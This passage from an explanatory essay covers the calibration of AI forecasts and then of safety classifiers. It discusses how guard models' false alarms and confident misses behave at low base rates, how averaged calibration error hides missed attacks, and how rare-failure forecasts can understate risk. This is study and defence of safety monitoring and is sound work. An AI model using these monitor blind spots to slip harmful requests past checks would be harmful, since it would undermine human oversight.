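In the simulated series, a sudden drop worsened the more capable models' forecasts when it followed accelerating growth, but not when it followed linear growth. Influenza, which grows less explosively than measles, showed no significant trend either way.

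The sign of the trend depended on the scoring rule. In the strategy game, Merrill and colleagues looked at four quantities that often fall: treasury, territory, population and number of cities. At the longest horizon, the correlation with capability was −0.50 under the CRPS. When they computed the Brier score from the probability each of the same forecasts implied for a single threshold, the correlation was +0.50.

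For example, two models might both give a 70% chance of more than 1,000 weekly cases, while one puts its 90th percentile at 5,000 cases and the other at 50,000. If the outbreak fades and only 500 cases occur, both models get a Brier score of 0.49 on the question about 1,000 cases. But the CRPS also reflects the error in each percentile. When the 90th percentile is too high, the loss there is a tenth of its distance from the outcome, which is 450 for the first model and 4,950 for the second.

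The more capable models lost their advantage at the 90th percentile. In the strategy game, the correlation between capability and performance at that percentile fell from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest, while the correlation at the 10th percentile changed little. More capable models detected the growth sooner and extrapolated it further.

Merrill and colleagues found a similar result when they compared Llama 3.1 models of two sizes, before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. On series that crashed, both greater size and the extra training made long-range forecasts worse. The extra training made the error at least ten times larger on 41% of those series for the smaller model and on 63% for the larger one.

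Knowledge of the subject helped only sometimes. Telling the models that the numbers were COVID-19 cases in a named country changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. The equivalent information made no difference for hyperinflation, although models recognized the crisis 46 out of 48 times when asked directly about the episodes. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilize them, but its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

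Some of these results should be given less weight. Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because the growth trend had broken in each case, and every simulated epidemic ended in decline. Judging forecasts only on such cases is another form of the forecaster's dilemma, because it penalizes a model for giving continued growth the correct probability. The strategy game and the measles data avoid that selection, and they give the weakest of the negative results, with 95% intervals that end at −0.02 and −0.03.

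Lee and colleagues later did not reproduce the result for the strategy game. Using newer models, new questions and 1,000 replays, they found that more capable models made better forecasts of quantities in the same game. The correlation was +0.59 and was positive at every horizon. The two studies differ in too many ways to say which difference explains the conflicting results, but the claim that capability makes such forecasts worse now depends mainly on the results for epidemics and prices.

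### Opposite errors on the same measles data

The two studies share three authors and a set of measles records covering 1,339 seasons in individual states between 1928 and 1962. Merrill and colleagues say that capable models put the upper end of their forecasts too high, but Lee and colleagues say that models put it too low. If a model's 75th percentile is right, the outcome should exceed it no more than 25% of the time. At 20 weeks, measles cases exceeded it 82% of the time on average. In the strategy game, 150 turns ahead, the figure was 56%.

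Both can be true, because one study counts misses and the other adds up their sizes. For example, over ten seasons, a model's 75th percentile could be 100 cases too low eight times and 10,000 cases too high twice. The outcome would exceed it 80% of the time. But under the usual loss for that percentile, each undershoot adds 75 to the total and each overshoot adds 2,500, so the two overshoots account for 89% of the loss. The studies also differ because one measures how models do on average, while the other measures how that changes with capability.

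Merrill and colleagues attribute the errors to routine seasons, in which the number of cases stayed far below a capable model's 90th percentile. But if outcomes passed the 75th percentile in four seasons out of five, such large overestimates should be uncommon. Breaking down the errors by model and season would show whether a few extreme forecasts explain the result.

On yes-or-no questions about rare disasters, the models' probabilities were too high. For quantities that had been growing quickly, their upper percentiles were usually too low and occasionally much too high. A correction for extremes learned from one kind of question could therefore make forecasts on the other kind worse.

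### The forecast about a Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, and by the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved one. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one that year.

AI solved two Millennium Prize problems. On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours. On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*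 (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof's 17 million lines with several proof-checking programs. Alexander wrote the day before Alpöge's announcement, so he was apparently referring to the September failure.

Whether the 5% forecast was a failure depends on the question's wording, which Alexander does not give. A similar question on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution, and Clay's rules require a two-year wait after publication. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute, Dan Mayland says he gave 2% for 2027 because of that rule, but 40% for 2030. The panel's medians for 2030 were about 20%. If Alexander's question used this wording, neither proof could count in 2026, and even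 5% would have been too high.

Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is stricter in another way, requiring an AI that works independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. A proof that a mathematician found by guiding Claude might not qualify. The median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

Even if the summer question simply asked whether AI would solve one of the problems by December, one event is weak evidence that the forecasters' probabilities were badly calibrated, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. If a panel gives 5% to each of 20 independent events, there is a 64% chance that at least one happens. People remember the events that happen and forget the rest, so a fair test would need the panel's full list of 5% forecasts.

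A single event can provide more evidence for choosing between two specific views. The event was four times as likely under a 20% forecast as under a 5% forecast. Suppose a reader was 90% sure that the panel's 5% forecasts about AI were calibrated, and otherwise suspected that such events happen half the time. After the event, the reader should be only about 47% sure. That figure depends on the alternative the reader had in mind beforehand and assumes that the reader didn't pick the question because of its answer.

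The second proof adds less than it seems to, because both proofs came from the same rapid improvement in AI's mathematical ability. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) describes 722 manuscripts on open problems, released by OpenAI on October 6, that came from the same improvement. A forecaster who had given each of those problems a 5% chance of being solved would have a terrible score on hundreds of questions, but would have made essentially one mistake, which was to underestimate that improvement.

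Ordinary questions about the same subject provide better evidence. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most people's. AI had reached 94% by September. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. In these cases, his error on the ordinary question was in the same direction as his error on the rare one.

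Superforecasters had earned their reputation mostly on geopolitics, and a good average there gave no warning of this failure. A record on ordinary questions about AI progress, such as the tournament's three benchmarks, would have given one. When an evaluator uses ordinary questions as a proxy for rare ones, their subject therefore matters at least as much as their number. Even within a subject, errors on some questions don't always carry over to others. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now, so raising every AI forecast in response to the benchmark errors would have made forecasts on those questions worse.

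## Language models' confidence on safety questions

Most safety questions concern rare events. Almost every request to a chatbot is harmless, so a model that always answered "not dangerous" would nearly always be right. Benchmarks for safety classifiers usually contain a much larger share of dangerous cases than real traffic does, so a classifier's error counts and probabilities on a benchmark don't mean the same thing in deployment.

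### False alarms at low base rates

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 99% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, 100 are dangerous, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Only 99 of the 10,098 flagged requests, about 1%, are dangerous.

For a base rate $b$, a catch rate $r$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the share of alarms that are right is

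$$\frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

When $b$ is tiny, the share of alarms that are right depends mostly on $f$. Catching all 100 dangerous requests would barely change this share, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 9%. For half the alarms to be right, the detector could flag only about 1 in 10,000 harmless requests.

The calibrated probability that a flagged request is dangerous also depends on the base rate. On a test set where half the requests are dangerous, it is 99%, because 99% of this detector's alarms are correct. In real traffic it is about 1%. If dangerous and harmless requests each look the same in use as in the test, a developer can correct for this by multiplying the odds by the new base-rate odds divided by the old. Here, odds of 99 to 1 in favor of danger become 101 to 1 against.

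An alarm that is right 1% of the time can still be worth acting on, because a flagged request is about 100 times as likely to be dangerous as an average one. Acting is worthwhile if a miss is more than 101 times as bad as a false alarm, which may be the case when acting means a quick review but not when it means banning a user. If a second detector with the same error rates also had to flag the request, about 50% of alarms would be correct, provided the two detectors' mistakes were unrelated.

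Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, measured the error rates of three guard models on 13 public datasets, giving each dataset equal weight. The last two columns apply those rates to traffic with lower base rates:

| | Dangerous cases caught | Harmless cases flagged | Correct alarms at 1 in 100 | Correct alarms at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 51% | 6% | 7.9% | 0.08% |
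| Qwen3Guard-8B | 54% | 7% | 7.2% | 0.08% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 41% | 10% | 4.0% | 0.04% |

These datasets include many kinds of attack, so ordinary traffic may be easier to classify, and the real false-alarm rates could be much lower. But at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the best of the three would need a false-alarm rate more than 1,000 times lower for half its alarms to be correct.

Faulkner and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.4, a much larger model, could check guard models' decisions. They gave it ten labeled examples from other datasets and asked it whether each decision was correct. GPT-5.4 was right about 84% of Granite Guardian's decisions, although only 58% of those decisions were correct. The two models' mistakes therefore overlap only partly, at least on benchmarks with many dangerous cases.

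### How harmless cases dilute confident misses

The worst error for a safety classifier is a confident miss, where it gives a dangerous case a near-zero probability of being dangerous. Such misses barely change the expected calibration error (ECE) when most cases are harmless.

Suppose a bin contains $n_b$ of the $N$ cases in a test, all with probabilities near zero. If one of those cases is dangerous instead of harmless, the observed frequency in the bin rises by $1/n_b$. The bin has a weight of $n_b/N$, so ECE changes by at most

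$$\frac{n_b}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{n_b} = \frac{1}{N}$$

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) proves that $m$ confident misses among $N$ requests add at most $m/N$ to the expected calibration error (ECE). If a detector assigns zero probability of danger to all 10,000 requests and 100 are dangerous, its ECE is 0.01. Adding 990,000 harmless requests that also get zero lowers the ECE to 0.0001, though the detector still misses every dangerous request.

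A detector that always outputs a probability of zero has an ECE equal to the base rate. At a base rate of 1%, a detector can therefore miss every positive case and still have an ECE of 0.01, which looks good next to the values around 0.1 that are common on balanced benchmarks.

Averaging also dilutes proper scores, but it affects skill scores less because the base-rate forecaster's score shrinks along with the model's. The detector that always outputs zero has a Brier skill score of about zero on both the small set and the large one.

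Biswas reports a detector with a pooled calibration error of 0.06 but an error of 0.91 on attacks alone. The second figure doesn't account for false alarms, so readers also need the false-alarm rate.

### Calibration studies of guard models

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared 13 guard models on seven benchmarks that they had kept out of their own model's training. Five of the models show how much the choice of measure matters:

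| Average over seven benchmarks (lower is better) | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 0.126 | 0.104 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.33 |

Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard have almost the same ECE, but Llama Guard 4's log score is more than three times as high. A model that always answered 50% would score 0.69, which is much better than Llama Guard 4's score. The likely reason is extreme confidence in wrong answers, which the log score penalizes much more heavily than the other two measures do.

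The two models are also poorly calibrated on different benchmarks. On PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, NemoGuard's ECE was 0.305 and Llama Guard 4's was 0.070. On BeaverTails, a set of chatbot replies, NemoGuard did better, with an ECE of 0.185 compared with 0.271 for Llama Guard 4. Averaging over the benchmarks hides these differences and makes the models look similarly calibrated.

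Lek and colleagues also measured how often each model was wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard, the best of the 13 models at ranking cases by danger, made substantially more of these errors than LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues built themselves. This rate combines confident misses with confident false alarms, so it doesn't show which model misses more dangerous cases. LLaDA-Guard's formula for turning scores into probabilities assumes that half of all cases are dangerous, so its good calibration on benchmarks would not carry over to real traffic without a correction.

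Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, tested what happens as the share of unsafe cases falls. They used seven models that read images and text, and two benchmarks in which 38% and 43% of the cases were unsafe. For each model, they compared the probability from a single prompt, chosen for its log score on training data, with the average probability over 15 rewordings of the prompt.

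Weng and colleagues then reweighted the cases to imitate lower base rates. To reach 5% on the first benchmark, for example, each unsafe case has to count about a twelfth as much as a safe one. The table counts the model–benchmark pairs, out of 14, in which one source was better and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero:

| Unsafe share | ECE favors average | ECE favors single prompt | Log score favors average | Log score favors single prompt |
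|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 2 | 13 | 0 |
| 25% | 13 | 1 | 13 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 3 | 13 | 1 |
| 5% | 10 | 4 | 12 | 1 |

Conclusions based on the log score stayed nearly the same as the share of unsafe cases changed, but those based on ECE reversed for some models. For Llama 3.2 on the second benchmark, averaging lowered ECE by 0.200 at the original share of unsafe cases and raised it by 0.066 at 5%, although the model's outputs were identical. A probability that is right when 43% of cases are unsafe is far too high when 5% are, so the change favors a source that happens to give low probabilities. Reweighting also can't add the varied harmless requests that a deployed system would receive.

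Assigning every image a 40.3% chance of being unsafe, the unsafe share in the training data, gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than averaging over prompts. The ECE was 0.022 versus 0.109 on one benchmark and 0.026 versus 0.163 on the other. However, the constant forecast had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level, while the average over prompts had 0.73. Recalibrated confidence from small Qwen2.5 models also had a low ECE because it varied little.

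Relying on a proper score alone can also mislead. For two of the seven models, the prompt with the best log score ranked the training images worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.37. Most of the other prompts produced fewer mistakes, but with much higher confidence in them. Recalibration can correct excessive confidence but not poor ranking, so an evaluator should recalibrate the candidate prompts before choosing among them.

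Thresholds did not transfer well either. Weng and colleagues set them to flag 5% of safe cases in the first benchmark's training data, but the same thresholds flagged 16% to 17% of safe cases in the second benchmark. Calibrating the scores first did not help, as 17% to 20% were then flagged. A team that planned for 500 false alarms per 10,000 safe cases would get at least 1,600.

ECE can also hide a failure when overconfidence on some questions cancels out underconfidence on others. If a model is 80% confident on two groups of equal size and is right 95% of the time on one and 65% on the other, its pooled calibration is perfect. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, found a large gap of this kind in a task unrelated to safety, choosing what a user wants from a voice assistant. On 1,000 Portuguese utterances, one model had an ECE of 0.045 overall and 0.312 for dates and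 times.

The median category had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.142, about three times the overall figure. Some of that gap comes from ECE's upward bias in small samples, since a category could contain as few as 30 answers.

Brom and Weigang also tested thresholds meant to guarantee a given accuracy among the answers a model decides alone. Thresholds based on the best estimate, with no margin for chance error, broke the guarantee more than 5% of the time in 147 of 190 evaluations. A method that tests each threshold statistically met the guarantee in all 190.

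### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Testing whether a model will ever fail badly in use is harder than testing whether a given request is dangerous. By the rule of three, a model that answers 1,000 queries without a failure could still fail on 0.3% of queries, which would mean three million failures in a billion.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of each query by measuring how likely it is to cause a failure, not just whether it caused one. A model might refuse a query 9,999 times out of 10,000 and comply once, which gives that query a risk of 0.01%. They convert each risk $p$ into a score

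$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

which rises with $p$, and take the ten highest scores in the test. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, they assume that for high scores

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit this line to the ten scores and extend it to rarer queries.

Suppose the line passes through a risk of $10^{-6}$ for the top query in 100 and $10^{-4}$ for the top query in 1,000. Each further tenfold increase in rarity multiplies the exponent by two-thirds. The forecast risk is 0.2% for the top query in 10,000, 1.7% for the top query in 100,000 and 6.5% for the top query in a million. Small risks also add up. If 1,000 queries each have a 0.1% risk, there is a 63% chance that at least one causes a failure.

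Jones and colleagues tested the method with model-written queries that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

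The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Most of the tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted whether the highest risk would exceed 50% in three cases out of four.

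The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ, and they point out that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Their largest forecasts were for three orders of magnitude more queries than the test used, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion would be an increase of six orders of magnitude.

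*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies three sources of error in a forecast based on a test's ten highest scores. Luck in which queries reach the top ten usually makes the forecast too high. If the true relationship is curved, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. If the test lacks a rare and especially risky kind of query, the forecast is always too low, because the ten highest scores carry no information about those queries. If such a kind makes up 1 in 10,000 queries, a test of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, while a million queries in use would contain about 100.

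Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, on real chatbot prompts marked as toxic. They counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for every model. Jones and colleagues had less trouble with underestimates, perhaps because one model wrote all their queries about a given substance from a single instruction, so the queries varied less than real prompts. A safety team would most want the forecast for real, varied traffic, where it made these models look safer than they were.

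Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst risks fall on the line. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold and also lowered the worst risk. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the error about threefold and improved forecasts on 33 of 40 held-out sets. The training requires risk scores for large sets of queries, so it is mainly useful for repeated forecasts on similar traffic.

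Instead of extrapolating, an evaluator can look for failures on purpose. In importance sampling, the evaluator makes risky inputs more common in the test and then gives each one less weight. If a kind of input is 100 times as common in the test as in use, each failure it causes counts as a hundredth of a failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) found that importance sampling beat a form of extrapolation based on the model's internal scores, and that both beat plain sampling. The study used small models and a narrow kind of output. Schwarzer and Niekum caution that deliberately causing many severe failures can itself be dangerous.

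### A worked evaluation report

In a hypothetical test, a model answers 10,000 safety questions, each by estimating the probability that a case is dangerous. The cases are 9,000 short requests and 1,000 long conversations, and before running the test, the evaluator decided to report results for the two groups separately. A total of 100 cases are dangerous. The model assigns a probability of 50% to 140 cases, of which 70 are dangerous, and 0.3% to the other 9,860, of which 30 are dangerous.

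| Whole set | Model | Base-rate forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | under 0.0001 | 0 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | under 0.0001 | 0 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.0034 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0065 | 0.0099 |
| Brier skill score (higher is better) | 0.34 | 0 |
| Log score (lower is better) | 0.030 | 0.056 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.85 | 0.50 |

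The model looks good on every line. Its calibration is almost perfect, and unlike the base-rate forecaster it can tell cases apart. Assume that a miss is 199 times as bad as a false alarm, so the decision threshold is 0.5% and the user acts on the 140 cases with a forecast of 50%. That gives 70 correct alarms, 70 false alarms and 30 misses. The strata show where the misses are:

| By stratum | Short requests | Long conversations |
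|---|---|---|
| Cases | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Dangerous cases | 80 | 20 |
| Dangerous cases implied by the forecasts | 97 | 3 |
| ECE | 0.002 | 0.017 |
| Brier skill score | 0.43 | −0.01 |
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| False alarms at the threshold | 70 | 0 |
| Misses at the threshold | 10 | 20 |
| Miss rate (95% interval) | 12.5% (6–22%) | 100% (83–100%) |

The line for misses shows that the model missed all 20 dangerous long conversations. It gave every long conversation a probability of 0.3%. Its forecasts are too low for long conversations and slightly too high for short requests, and these errors cancel in the pooled figures. Even for long conversations alone, an ECE of 0.017 might not worry someone who didn't know that the base rate is 2%.

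Looking at long conversations separately also changes what the user should do. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 199, the model's decisions produce a total loss of 6,040, of which 3,980 comes from long conversations. Checking every long conversation would reduce that 3,980 to 980, all from false alarms. Using the model for short requests and checking all long conversations would bring the total down to 3,040, about half.

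The report should also state the base rate of dangerous cases expected in use. In this test, 1% of cases are dangerous and half of the model's alarms are correct. If only 1 case in 10,000 were dangerous, and the catch rate and false-alarm rate stayed the same, about 1% of the alarms would be correct.

The interval for the long conversations is narrow enough to rule out bad luck. If the forecasts were accurate, the expected number of dangerous cases would be three, and 20 would occur in fewer than one in a billion tests. But the interval is valid only if the conversations are independent. If all 20 were variants of one request, they would be closer to a single observation. Someone should also check the 20 labels by hand, because the finding depends entirely on them. If there had been only three dangerous long conversations and the model had missed them all, the interval for the miss rate would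 run from 29% to 100%, and the evaluator would need to collect more dangerous cases to learn how bad the problem is.
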